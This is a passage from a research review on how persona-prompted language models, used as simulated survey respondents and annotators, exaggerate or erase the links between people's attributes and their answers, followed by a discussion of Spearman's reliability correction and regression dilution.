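Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found a milder version of this pattern in a much larger sample than Chen and colleagues used. For each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries, they built a persona from the person's attributes, including personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as each persona. The researchers used the same attributes to predict the human and the simulated answers, so differences between the samples can't explain the results.

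The table scales all variation so that the variance of the human answers is 1. The first column is theirs, and the other two are approximate calculations from their figures.

| Source of answers | Variance the persona explains | Remaining variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Both distortions appear here. Variation between people with the same profile mostly disappears, and differences between profiles grow. Gemini's variance between profiles is 3.2 times the human figure, and GPT-5-mini's is 2.4 times. Gaps and slopes are measured on the scale of standard deviations, where the simulated profiles are about 1.8 and 1.6 times as far apart as real ones. Gemini's total variance is close to the human total, so a check on total variance would miss most of the problem.

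The correlation with the matched individual was still only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Even a perfect prediction from the profile would reach only about 0.44 (the square root of 0.19), because people with the same profile disagree. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer of real people with that profile. If the models captured nothing about a person beyond this average, their correlations with individuals should be about 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26 and 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24, which is only slightly below the actual figures.

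Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't recover the missing differences between individuals. Suchecki and Florès found that repeated answers for one persona varied only 12% as much as answers from real people with the same profile. Even if that figure were higher, random variation between runs would add noise without showing which person holds which view.

The links to personal values were the most exaggerated. Values accounted for about a third of the variation that the persona explained in human answers, but more than half in Gemini's and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's. On the table's scale, their contribution rose from about 0.06 to more than 0.30. The attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate. When the researchers removed the three most influential attributes from the prompt, the persona explained about half as much variation, but the model relied more heavily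 on some of the remaining attributes, which can strengthen their links to the answers.

### Where the variation goes

The loss of variation depends heavily on the questions. *Item-Mean Surrogates* puts the median ratio of simulated to human spread at 0.49 and 0.63 for two large collections of social science studies, but at 0.99 for four questions from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a survey about politics. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports nearly normal variance on partisan questions and severe losses on questions of personal judgment. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated Singaporeans varied on average about a quarter as much as real ones on WVS questions. The exception was homosexuality, a contested moral issue in Singapore, on which the simulated answers kept about 70% of the human variation.

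This pattern makes sense if models vary their answers mainly by group. On a partisan question, large differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans can make up for the missing disagreement within each party, so total disagreement looks about right. On a question of personal taste, the prompt contains little that could distinguish one person from another.

Part of the loss would occur with any prediction method, because best guesses vary less than the true values. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, a random forest (a standard statistical prediction method) kept 72% of the human variance, while the language models kept 67–85%.

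However, some models' predictions about a group are far too certain. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, tested GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 on two ANES questions, about abortion and unauthorised immigrants. For each of 395 subgroups that combined sex, race, education and religion, they calculated the probability each model gave to every answer.

On abortion, at least 95% of respondents gave the same answer in about 40% of the human subgroups, but in 80% of the subgroups simulated by GPT-4 or the largest Llama. On immigration, the figure was about 30% for humans and close to 100% for GPT-4 and the two larger Llamas. The human subgroups probably look more united than they are, because the 6,475 people were split into 395 subgroups averaging only 16 people each, and any subgroup with one person counts as unanimous.

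Li and colleagues used the models' probabilities rather than single answers, and the probabilities themselves were too extreme. The uniformity therefore did not come from a setting that always returns the likeliest answer. The researchers suggest it arises because models are trained to maximise the chance of a correct prediction, which favours the majority view, but their study doesn't test that explanation directly.

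### Attitudes that move together too closely

When a simulation exaggerates how strongly attitudes are linked to an attribute, it also exaggerates how strongly the attitudes are linked to each other. Suppose the answers to two questions each have a correlation of 0.20 with age, and nothing else connects them. Their correlation with each other will be 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. If a simulation raises each correlation with age to 0.38, the correlation between the answers rises to 0.14. If it gives every age group a single answer to each question, the correlation between the answers becomes 1.

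Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found this kind of excess when they compared 28 language models with the 2024 GSS on 52 attitude questions. They measured how much of the variation in answers could be explained by a single dimension, such as how liberal or conservative someone is. That share was substantially higher for the simulated respondents. Holding demographic traits fixed reduced it far more for the models than for people, so much of the extra consistency came from the traits in the prompt.

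Suchecki and Florès also found that simulated answers to their 15 questions varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for people. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) compares each person's whole set of answers rather than answers to one question at a time. None of the language models it tested covered the range of real respondents as well as a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model that combines each question's distribution with the correlations between questions.

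The excess also appears when the prompt includes much more than demographics. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) used three surveys that asked people whether they believed false claims and would share them. Two were American, on health (486 people) and climate change (377), and one was South Korean, on the politics of the pandemic (708). The prompts described each person's demographics, attitudes, media habits and regular contacts. The models were GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4.1 Fast and OLMo 3.1 32B.

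| Survey | Correlation of belief and sharing: human, simulated | Variance in belief explained by the profile: human, simulated | Variance in sharing explained by the profile: human, simulated | Correlation with the individual: belief, sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.61, 0.93 | 7%, 83% | 19%, 86% | 0.24, 0.28 |
| Climate | 0.42, 0.96 | 10%, 76% | 21%, 75% | 0.29, 0.15 |
| Korean politics | 0.34, 0.75 | 23%, 74% | 4%, 58% | 0.32, 0.02 |

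People sometimes share a claim they don't believe, perhaps because it is funny or signals which side they are on. The simulated respondents hardly ever separated believing a claim from sharing it. In the Korean survey, the profile explained 58% of the variance in the simulated answers about sharing, yet those answers had almost no relation to the real individuals' answers.

These figures overstate how predictable any one model is, because Choi and colleagues averaged all the models' answers before calculating the figures. Averaging removes much of the random variation, which remains in the human data because each person answered each question only once.

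### Links that the models weakened, lost or reversed

In the same surveys, people's social networks helped to predict what they believed and shared. The network details included how many people someone talked to and, in the American health survey, those people's politics. Removing these details substantially reduced the predictive power of a regression on the human answers but had little or no effect on a regression on the simulated answers, even though the details were in the prompt. The simulated answers depended instead on attitudes and behaviour, such as trust in science, political leaning and social media use.

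Choi and colleagues looked for a reason in about 42,600 explanations the models wrote and in samples of OLMo's training text. The explanations often mentioned political leaning and trust in science but seldom social networks, and the training text often connected misinformation with social media use and trust in science. They describe this evidence as exploratory. It fits the idea that models exaggerate relationships people often write about and miss the ones they don't, but it doesn't prove that the training text is the cause.

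Links can disappear when a model gives every group the same answer. In Li and colleagues' study, the models' answers on immigration differed little between subgroups, so simulated religion or education could have almost no link to those answers. On abortion, GPT-4 mostly chose the option that it should always be available when the prompt mentioned up to three attributes. When the researchers added religion as a fourth, it mostly chose to permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. Simulated women's average opinion therefore depended on which other attributes the prompt included, which can't happen when researchers average real women's answers.

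Direct evidence of reversed links is more limited. Li and colleagues cite Bisbee and colleagues (2024), who found that regression coefficients linking respondents' characteristics to their opinions sometimes changed sign when simulated answers replaced real ones. Chen and colleagues found that simulations with Sonnet ranked the wrong group first for half of the question–attribute pairs on the GSS and 72% on the WVS. Such an error is a reversed link when there are only two groups, but it may be less serious when there are many, because the order hardly matters if the real groups barely differ.

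Zhang and Ma found one clear reversal, which was between two judgments (risk and benefit) rather than between an attribute and a judgment. People who think an activity or product is risky usually think it has fewer benefits. Twins running on Qwen 2.5 Max showed a positive correlation, and reproduced the human pattern for none of the four examples tested: bicycles, alcohol, pesticides and chemicals. Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b reproduced it for three of the four.

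### Results from newer models

None of these comparisons included the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. But so far, more capable models have not reliably reduced the exaggeration. Chen and colleagues found a higher median index for Sonnet 4.6 than for the smaller Haiku 4.5 on both surveys. When Peng and colleagues repeated their tests with GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, none exceeded the average correlation of 0.232 that GPT-4.1 reached with its randomness setting at zero.

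In Zhang and Ma's study, whether newer models did better depended on the task. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 well-known effects from psychology experiments, compared with seven for the two older DeepSeek versions. Gemma 4, also a recent model, reproduced only five, but it had the best overall agreement with real people when predicting their answers to a personality questionnaire.

### More relevant information and calibration

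That questionnaire measures the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and openness. Zhang and Ma varied what the twins' prompts contained and tested DeepSeek V4-Flash, Qwen 3.5 Plus, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b. Twins given only demographics did worse than twins given the full set of earlier answers. The difference remained after Zhang and Ma adjusted the correlations between human and simulated trait scores for random error in both, so noise alone can't explain it. A shorter prompt containing only the answers most closely related to the traits did nearly as well as the full one.

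Richer prompts also improved the links between traits and other psychological scales, which are similar to attribute–preference links. But even the best twins did not reproduce how the questions within each trait relate to one another. More than half of the questions were tied to their trait significantly more or less strongly than they are among people, and often too strongly, much like the attitudes in Barrie and Cerina's study.

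Zhang and Ma then tried to correct the twins' answers. They used real answers from some participants to estimate the correction and tested it on the rest. Their first method reshaped the distribution of simulated answers to match the distribution of human answers. This consistently lowered the correlations between the twins' answers and those of the people they simulated. Simulated answers can have the right distribution even when the wrong twins give the high and low ones.

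The second method estimated the twins' average error on each question and removed it. This largely eliminated differences between the average trait scores of humans and twins. It had little effect on how well twins distinguished one person from another, because subtracting the same amount from everyone's answer to a question can't change the order of the answers.

A third version also used regression to weight each twin's original answer. It reduced the errors in people's trait scores and improved the match across questions within each person. The corrected scores also came closer to the human links between traits and other scales, most reliably when a quarter or half of the participants had supplied real answers. Adding demographic details to the correction made little difference.

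## What simulated annotators do to these links

Survey respondents all answer the same few questions, whereas annotators rate many different texts, judging how offensive a comment is, how polite an email is or whether a chatbot's reply is safe. These tasks are closer to preference labelling than opinion surveys are. The links between attributes and responses are also much weaker among human annotators than among survey respondents. Most studies of simulated annotators measure how well the model agrees with people, not how much its ratings differ between groups.

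### How much of a rating depends on the annotator

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, regressed human annotations on the annotators' attributes in ten datasets. They gave each text its own baseline, since some comments offend nearly everyone. The marginal R² is the share of the variance in annotations that attributes explain, and the conditional R² is the share that attributes and texts explain together. In the table, the text's share is the conditional R² minus the marginal R².

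| What people rated | Attributes (marginal R²) | The text | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 106,035 posts | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| Social acceptability, 9,740 situations | 9.7% | 33.5% | 56.8% |
| Irony | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% |
| Toxicity, 626 tweets | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Sentiment | 3.6% | 29.3% | 67.1% |
| Social bias | 3.1% | 72.7% | 24.2% |
| Offensiveness | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
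| Toxicity, 299 posts | 1.7% | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Politeness | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Social acceptability, 291 situations | 0.5% | 50.8% | 48.7% |

By comparison, attributes explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, although those attributes included political attitudes and behaviour.

Later studies give similar figures. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), demographics account for 8% of the variance in people's sexism labels. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that no single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement about a text in any of three datasets. Overall agreement was 63–71%, and two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different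 groups.

Hu and Collier's regression fits a single effect for each attribute across all texts. If one group finds some comments more offensive than other people do and other comments less offensive, the differences can cancel out, making the attribute appear to explain almost nothing.

### Why a weak link is easy to get wrong

For politeness, for example, attributes explain 1.4% of the variance. If all of this came from one attribute with two equal groups, and ratings had a standard deviation of one point on the five-point scale, the groups' averages would differ by about 0.24 points. A model that gives whole-number ratings can reproduce this gap only if changing the persona moves its rating by one point on about a quarter of the texts. The link disappears if the rating never moves, and the gap is about four times too large if it moves on every text.

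Reliably detecting a gap of 0.24 points takes roughly 550 independent ratings, and distinguishing it from a gap half that size takes at least four times as many. A small study could therefore miss a serious distortion.

Hu and Collier tested how the strength of the link between people's attributes and their answers affects simulation. They took 21 questions from the 2012 American National Election Studies, each with two sets of attributes, and asked models to answer as 600 real respondents. The better the attributes predicted people's answers, the better the simulated answers predicted them. One of the best models, Tulu 2 70B, captured 81% of the variance that a regression on the attributes could explain. But when the attributes explained less than 10% of the variance, as in most annotation datasets, the simulated answers often explained almost none.

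This measures agreement with individuals and can't show whether the simulated gaps between groups were too small. Hu and Collier regressed the human answers on the simulated ones, which rescales the simulated answers to fit the human ones. A model that doubled every gap would therefore score the same as one that got every gap right.

### Persona ratings and individual annotators

Persona prompts have produced modest and uneven gains in predicting individual annotators' ratings. Hu and Collier tested six models from 2023 on samples from four of their datasets. For the 626 tweets, GPT-4 explained 56% of the variance in human ratings without annotator attributes in the prompt and 53% with them, while Llama 2 70B improved from 17% to 40%. Attributes explained only about 3% of the variance in that sample, so most of Llama's improvement must have come from something else. The longer prompt may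 have helped it rate the texts themselves.

In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with newer models. Llama 3.3 70B, QwQ 32B, OLMo 2 13B and Mistral Nemo each took on an annotator's demographic profile and gave a short reason followed by a rating. The baseline gave every text the dataset's mean rating. Safety ratings ran from 1 to 3 and the others from 1 to 5.

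| What people rated | Correlation with human ratings: Llama | Correlation: other three models | Average error: Llama | Average error: mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 0.47 | 0.28 to 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Politeness | 0.50 | 0.22 to 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Safety of chatbot replies | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Doctors' communication | 0.23 | 0.17 to 0.25 | 1.02 | 0.87 |
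| Toxicity | 0.41 | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.93 | 1.05 |

Llama beat the mean rating on three of the five datasets. The other models did worse than the mean on every dataset, except QwQ on safety.

The agreement that Xu and colleagues describe as moderate reveals little about attributes, because the correlations include differences between texts. A model can reach a correlation of 0.50 on politeness just by identifying rude emails. In Hu and Collier's sample from the same politeness dataset, GPT-4's ratings without any persona explained 34% of the variance, equivalent to a correlation of 0.58.

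### Learning about groups or about individuals

A model trained on annotators' past ratings might learn the links that a prompted model gets wrong. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five datasets with 147,297 annotations from 2,614 people. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both.

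When the test set contained new texts but annotators from the training data, attributes improved the predictions and ID numbers improved them much more. Adding attributes to the ID number made no substantial difference. When the annotators were new, neither attributes nor ID numbers helped noticeably. The gains from attributes had come mainly from annotators whose combination of attributes was unique. If only one person in the data is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, her profile works as an ID number, and the model learns her habits instead of anything general about Hispanic women.

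An earlier paper, *The ecological fallacy in annotation* (Orlikowski and others, 2023), is named after the underlying mistake, which is to assume that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. Both papers are about how well models predict individual ratings. A model given annotators' attributes could reproduce a small gap between groups and still predict new annotators' ratings no better than it would without the attributes, because a gap that explains 2% of the variance barely changes individual predictions.

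Xu and colleagues had more success with a specialised design. Their model contains several small networks, called experts, and selects two or three for each rating based on the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographics. Trained on human annotations, it had the lowest error for every demographic group on toxicity and for most groups on offensiveness. On four of the five datasets, 85–92% of annotators appeared in both the training and test data, so this model too may have learned individuals' habits. That can't be the whole explanation, because it did particularly well on toxicity, where the overlap was only 40%.

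They then added simulated annotations to the training data. The number added ranged from half the number of human annotations to enough to give every text the same number of annotations. Some versions of the model trained on the simulated data first and the human data second. Others trained on a mix of the two, with or without extra weight for simulated ratings that seemed trustworthy and came from rarer groups. Mixing reduced the error on offensiveness and safety. It mostly made no difference on politeness, and it did not help with ratings of doctors' communication, which depend heavily on personal experience.

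In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, adding ratings from randomly chosen personas helped more than adding ratings from personas selected to cover different demographic clusters. This suggests that the benefit came from more data rather than better information about groups. The results were judged by average error, so the experiment doesn't show whether the simulated annotations strengthened or weakened the links that the final model learned.

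### Closer to some groups than others

Other studies measure which groups a model's ratings resemble most. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o and Claude with annotators who rated offensiveness and politeness on a five-point scale. Without personas, the models' offensiveness ratings were about 0.2 points further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators'. The distance between the models' offensiveness ratings and an annotator's also grew by 0.01 points with each year of the annotator's age, or 0.4 points over 40 years. Annotators' attributes explained little of the overall distance between the models' ratings and people's.

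*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports no consistent or substantial bias towards any demographic group. Disagreement among the human annotators predicted the models' errors far better than demographic group did.

*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, June 2026) profiles each of four small Llama and Qwen models using the cases where the model chose a label that no human annotator had chosen. It then ranks the annotators of one offensiveness dataset by their similarity to that profile. If similarity were unrelated to demographics, about 25% of each group would be in the most similar quarter of annotators. With profiles built from three other datasets, the figure was 28–29% for women aged 30–50 from Oceania and 21–22% for men aged 18–30 from sub-Saharan Africa.

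Lai and colleagues call this pattern robust because it hardly varied between models. But every comparison used the same annotators, including only 169 men in the sub-Saharan African group, and with so few people a share can easily differ from 25% by three points by chance. When the profiles came from the offensiveness dataset itself, the figure for these men ranged from 13% with one Llama model to 27% with another.

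None of these results measures a link in simulated data, because a model without a persona can't produce one, even if its ratings resemble a particular group's.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested how naming a group in the prompt changes the way 23 open-weight models rate intimacy, offensiveness and politeness. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the five possible ratings with the ratings of real people in the group. When the prompt named no group, the models were closest to White and college-educated annotators. Naming the group moved the models' ratings closer to those of majority groups but further from those of minority groups, most strongly on offensiveness. Only models that had been through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, showed this pattern. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found no general difference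 in error between large and small groups, with a few exceptions.

When a persona prompt moves a model's ratings away from those of a minority group, the link between group and ratings can have either weakened or grown. Suppose Black annotators rate a comment 3.4 on average and White annotators 3.0, and a model without a persona rates it 3.1. With a White persona, the model gives 3.0. With a Black persona, it might give 3.0 or 3.8. Both ratings are 0.4 points from Black annotators' true average, compared with 0.3 without a persona, but 3.0 erases the gap between the groups and 3.8 doubles it.

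Schäfer and colleagues' distances have the same limitation. They don't show whether the model's rating was too high or too low, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a group's average.

The study also shows why a change in ratings isn't evidence that a model has used an attribute correctly. Adding demographics raised or lowered the average rating by 0.16 to 0.25 points, but irrelevant details, such as a star sign or house number, sometimes changed ratings more. Some demographic details did have a consistent pattern, which the irrelevant ones lacked. For example, Claude's politeness ratings changed more with older personas.

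### Group averages

Averaging over a group largely cancels out individual differences that attributes can't explain, just as it does random errors. Wang and colleagues point out that averaging over n annotators divides the variance of this noise by n but leaves any systematic difference between groups intact.

An October 2026 study asked nine models whether annotators would find a text offensive. One prompt left out the annotators' attributes, another listed them, and a third also asked the model to reason about how they might matter. The table averages over all models and three datasets. The first column is accuracy, so higher is better, and the others are squared errors, so lower is better.

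| Prompt | Individual annotators | Group averages | Averages over all annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attributes | 0.587 | 0.263 | 0.191 |
| Attributes | 0.589 | 0.230 | 0.132 |
| Attributes and reasoning | 0.588 | 0.235 | 0.128 |

Attributes made almost no difference to predictions about individuals but clearly improved the averages. But some of the improvement has little to do with differences between groups. It was largest for the average over all annotators, where those differences mostly cancel out. Wang and colleagues found that models without attributes were too confident that people would agree. The models estimated in 37% of cases that under 10% of annotators would object to a text, but this was true in only 17% of cases. Mentioning attributes reduced the 37% to about 26%. A correction like this can bring every group's average closer to the truth while leaving the gaps between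 them unchanged.

Another part of the study, which comes closer to measuring the link, had the models predict whether a particular annotator would be more likely than average to find the text offensive, less likely, or neither. Wang and colleagues averaged these predictions for each group and compared them with the group's real tendency. When the prompt only listed the attributes, the prediction was "neither" for the vast majority of annotators. With explicit reasoning, the predictions matched the real tendencies better, both in which groups were more easily offended and in the direction of the difference.

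The comparison covers only the direction of each gap because the models' estimates of its size were unstable, so it doesn't show whether the simulated gaps were the right size. The models were also barely better than chance at identifying texts that affected a group differently than usual.

### Measuring the gap itself

None of these studies fits the same regression to human and simulated labels and compares the coefficients. Researchers have made nearly the same comparison with survey answers, as Suchecki and Florès did for 28 countries, but hardly ever with the kinds of labels that developers use to train or evaluate chatbots. It would take little extra work, because Hu and Collier's regression needs only ratings, attributes and a label for each text. Anyone with simulated ratings of the same texts could fit it to both sets.

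Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024), in *Personas with Attitudes*, come closest to testing what simulated annotators do to these links. They took persona descriptions that mentioned neither race nor politics, such as a hotel receptionist who hates fake news, and inserted the word "black" or "conservative". Two small models then rated the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5. Some posts were in African-American English and others were hostile to Black people. Sap and colleagues (2022) had found that conservative human annotators rated the posts in African-American English as more toxic and the hostile posts as less toxic. Black annotators rated the hostile posts as slightly more toxic than White annotators did.

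| Posts | Model | Black personas | Conservative personas | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American English | Qwen2 7B | 3.39 | 3.43 | −0.04 |
| African-American English | Mistral 7B | 2.67 | 2.76 | −0.09 |
| Anti-Black | Qwen2 7B | 4.69 | 4.61 | +0.08 |
| Anti-Black | Mistral 7B | 4.51 | 4.58 | −0.07 |

Three of the four gaps are in the direction expected from the human findings, and the fourth is reversed. All four are tiny, and only Qwen's effects on anti-Black posts were statistically significant. Fröhling and colleagues compared the direction of the effects with the human study but not their size, so the apparent attenuation is unconfirmed. Ratings of anti-Black posts were also so close to the maximum of 5 that there was little room for a gap.

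Averaging hides large differences on individual posts. One friendly greeting contained a reclaimed racial slur, and Qwen rated it 2.31 points lower with Black personas than with conservative ones.

In one example from Occhipinti and colleagues, a model produced a gender gap that was absent from the human ratings. Four men and four women rated a comment criticising men who tell women what to do with their bodies. Both groups' ratings averaged 2.5 out of 5, although the women disagreed more among themselves. Weighted by the probabilities that Llama 70B gave them, the simulated ratings average about 2.5 with a male persona and 1.2 with a female one, a gap of 1.25 points. Eight people and one comment can't establish a general pattern.

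### The same attribute, conveyed differently

A simulated gap also depends on how the model learns about the attribute. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, January 2026) compared six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or race to seven models. Four of them stated the attribute outright or gave a typical name, in either the user's message or the system prompt (the developer's background instructions). The other two used earlier conversations, real or AI-generated. The models then answered questions about topics such as health, salaries and personal disputes.

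The answers were highly correlated between methods (0.91 to 0.96), but the methods led to very different conclusions about groups. Weeber and colleagues tested 24 combinations of task and attribute. They found significant differences between groups in one combination when a name appeared in the system prompt, nine with real conversations, and 20 when the user stated the attribute. At least one other method produced exactly the same differences in only two of the nine found with real conversations.

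The models were answering these users, not judging on their behalf, so there is no human gap between groups to compare with the results. But the correlations are high for the same reason as those for persona ratings. Most of the variation is between questions, so a method can change or reverse a small gap between groups without affecting the correlation much. On two of the tasks, judging personal disputes and writing about political issues, the difference between Black and White users reversed depending on whether the model saw earlier conversations or the user stated their race.

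## Adjusting for reliability

If simulated judgments change from one run or wording to the next, some of their variation is noise. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman showed how to estimate what a correlation would have been without noise. His correction is simple to calculate, but it works only if the errors are random and the estimate of reliability captures all of them.

### Spearman's formula

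corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of Ŷ)

Suppose annotators' ages and their simulated ratings have a correlation of 0.245, and a third of the variance in the ratings is random error. The ratings then have a reliability of 2/3. Age has a reliability of 1, because the developer sets it in the prompt. The corrected correlation is 0.245/√(1 × 2/3), or 0.30. If the attribute were instead a score from a short questionnaire about values, with a reliability of 0.8, the corrected correlation would be 0.34.

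To correct a slope, the analyst divides it by the reliability of the predictor alone, without taking the square root. In the earlier example, where noisy ratings predicted hours of chatbot use, the slope fell from 1 to 0.67, and dividing by 2/3 restores it. When simulated judgments are the outcome, classical error leaves the slope unbiased, so it needs no correction. Dividing a correct gap of 20 points by 2/3 would inflate it to 30.

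The correction scales up the uncertainty along with the estimate. If the correlation of 0.245 has a standard error of 0.05, the corrected one has a standard error of at least 0.06. In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker repeats several of the psychologist Paul Muchinsky's warnings, including that corrected correlations are unsuitable for significance tests and not directly comparable with uncorrected ones.

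The formula drew criticism from the start. Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, reports that the statistician Karl Pearson had found correlations of about 0.5 between brothers in both mental and physical characteristics. Spearman corrected the mental correlation to 0.8. Pearson replied that the formula was "clearly wrong", since it could give correlations above 1. Spearman blamed sampling error for such results and advised researchers to record them as 1. Another critic, William Brown, argued that measurement errors weren't really random. In 1910, Spearman and Brown both published a proof, stressing the crucial condition that the errors in different measurements must be unrelated.

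### Estimating reliability by measuring twice

If the errors are unrelated, two measurements of the same thing share only the true value, so their covariance is Var(Y). Dividing this by the variance of a single measurement gives the reliability, Var(Y) / (Var(Y) + Var(e)). The correlation between two repeated measurements therefore estimates the reliability of one.

Averaging several measurements raises reliability because the errors partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of K measurements, where R is the reliability of one:

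reliability of the average = K × R / (1 + (K − 1) × R)

In an example from *Procedures in employment psychology*, an old textbook, doubling the length of a test raises its reliability from 0.50 to 0.67. The table applies the formula to simulated ratings with a reliability of 2/3 and a true correlation of 0.30 with age.

| Draws averaged for each judgment | Reliability | Observed correlation with age |
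|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.245 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.268 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.286 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.293 |

Extra draws from a language model are inexpensive, so a developer dealing only with this kind of noise could average ten of them and would hardly need the correction.

Reliability also depends on how much the true values vary. According to the same textbook, a test with a reliability of 0.50 in one group should have a reliability of 0.87 in a group whose scores are twice as spread out. This matters for annotation, where much of the variation is between texts. Suppose texts account for 80% of the variance in simulated ratings, lasting differences between simulated annotators for 15%, and random variation between runs for 5%. Two runs then have a correlation of 0.95 across all ratings, but the reliability for any single text is only 15/20, or 0.75. A developer who calculates the correlation with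 age separately for each text should use 0.75, which raises the correlation by 15%, whereas using 0.95 would raise it by less than 3%.

### Blood pressure, salt and regression dilution

Noise in a predictor weakens its estimated slope, an effect epidemiologists call regression dilution. Their best-known correction concerns diastolic blood pressure, which fluctuates, so one reading at the start of a study is a poor guide to someone's long-term average. *Blood pressure, stroke, and coronary heart disease* (1990), an overview in the *Lancet*, combined nine studies of 420,000 people, who had 843 strokes and 4,856 coronary events over an average of ten years. Correcting for the fluctuations made the associations with disease about 60% stronger than in earlier analyses, which implies a reliability of roughly 0.63 (1/1.6). After the correction, a long-term diastolic pressure 10 mm Hg lower was associated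 with at least 56% less stroke and 37% less coronary heart disease.

The formula suits this case because blood pressure is the predictor, and a chance high reading on one day should have little to do with a stroke years later. Correcting estimates for salt is more difficult. Davey Smith and Phillips (1996), in *Inflation in epidemiology*, criticised how researchers had corrected the results of Intersalt, an international study of sodium and blood pressure. After adjusting for weight and other factors, a large difference in sodium excretion (100 mmol a day) went with a 1.0 mm Hg difference in systolic blood pressure. The original correction raised that to 2.2 mm Hg, and a later one to 3.2. The projected reduction in cardiovascular deaths from eating less salt was 4% with the uncorrected estimate and 21% with the latest corrected one.

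Davey Smith and Phillips mainly objected that the errors in the two measurements may be related. If a person's blood pressure tends to be higher on days when their sodium is higher, measuring both on the same day weakens the association less than the formula assumes, so the corrected association is too strong. A study of 65 people in the Gambia had found fluctuations of this kind. They also complained that researchers seldom check this assumption and tend to correct the link they are interested in but not the control variables, even though correcting those might shrink the link.

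### Which agreement to use for a simulated judge

In 1923, Truman Kelley, another pioneer of test theory, objected to measuring reliability by giving people the same test twice. Traub explains that Kelley wanted the two tests to be similar but not identical, because people may remember their answers and repeat their errors. The obvious way to measure a simulated judge's reliability, running the same prompt twice, is the equivalent of giving a person the same test twice.

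A language model can repeat its mistakes across runs without remembering earlier ones, because it tends to make the same mistakes when given the same prompt. If two runs have a correlation of 0.95, the correction multiplies a link by 1/√0.95, or 1.026, an increase of under 3%. The correction would be the same whether the model's answers matched people's perfectly or, like those of the twins in Peng and colleagues' study, had a correlation of only 0.20 with them.

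Averaging more runs doesn't reduce these persistent errors. If they vary as much across annotators as the true preferences do, the reliability can't exceed 0.5, even though the agreement between averaged runs approaches 1 as the number of runs grows.

A developer could instead compare reworded prompts, different models, or the model and the person it simulates. Each comparison detects different errors.

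| Judgments compared | Errors that lower the agreement | Errors that remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of one model and prompt | random variation between runs | any mistake the model repeats |
| Reworded prompts, one model | the above, plus sensitivity to wording | mistakes the model makes under every wording |
| Different models | the above, plus mistakes peculiar to one model | mistakes the models share, such as exaggerating the role of politics |
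| The model and the person | all of these, plus noise in the person's own answer | whether the errors are related to the attribute |

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) measured several of these differences in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* by repeatedly asking models to choose between the same two business descriptions, changing one element of the request at a time. Even without changes, GPT-4o's probability of choosing the first business ranged from 0.68 to 0.92 over 100 requests. Rearranging the clauses of the question shifted the result by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, but using synonyms made no significant difference. Adding that Elon Musk backed one of the businesses shifted the result by 13 points compared with naming an unknown backer.

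Changing the model's role produced the largest shifts. Its choices differed by 69 points between the roles of environmental activist and investor, and by 85 points between the activist and the company's founder. Camuffo and colleagues treat this as unwanted variation and recommend a neutral role by default. But in a study of how occupation affects preferences, the difference between roles would be the simulated link. A developer estimating reliability for that study should reword the prompt but keep the persona's attributes fixed, because otherwise the correction will treat the link as noise.

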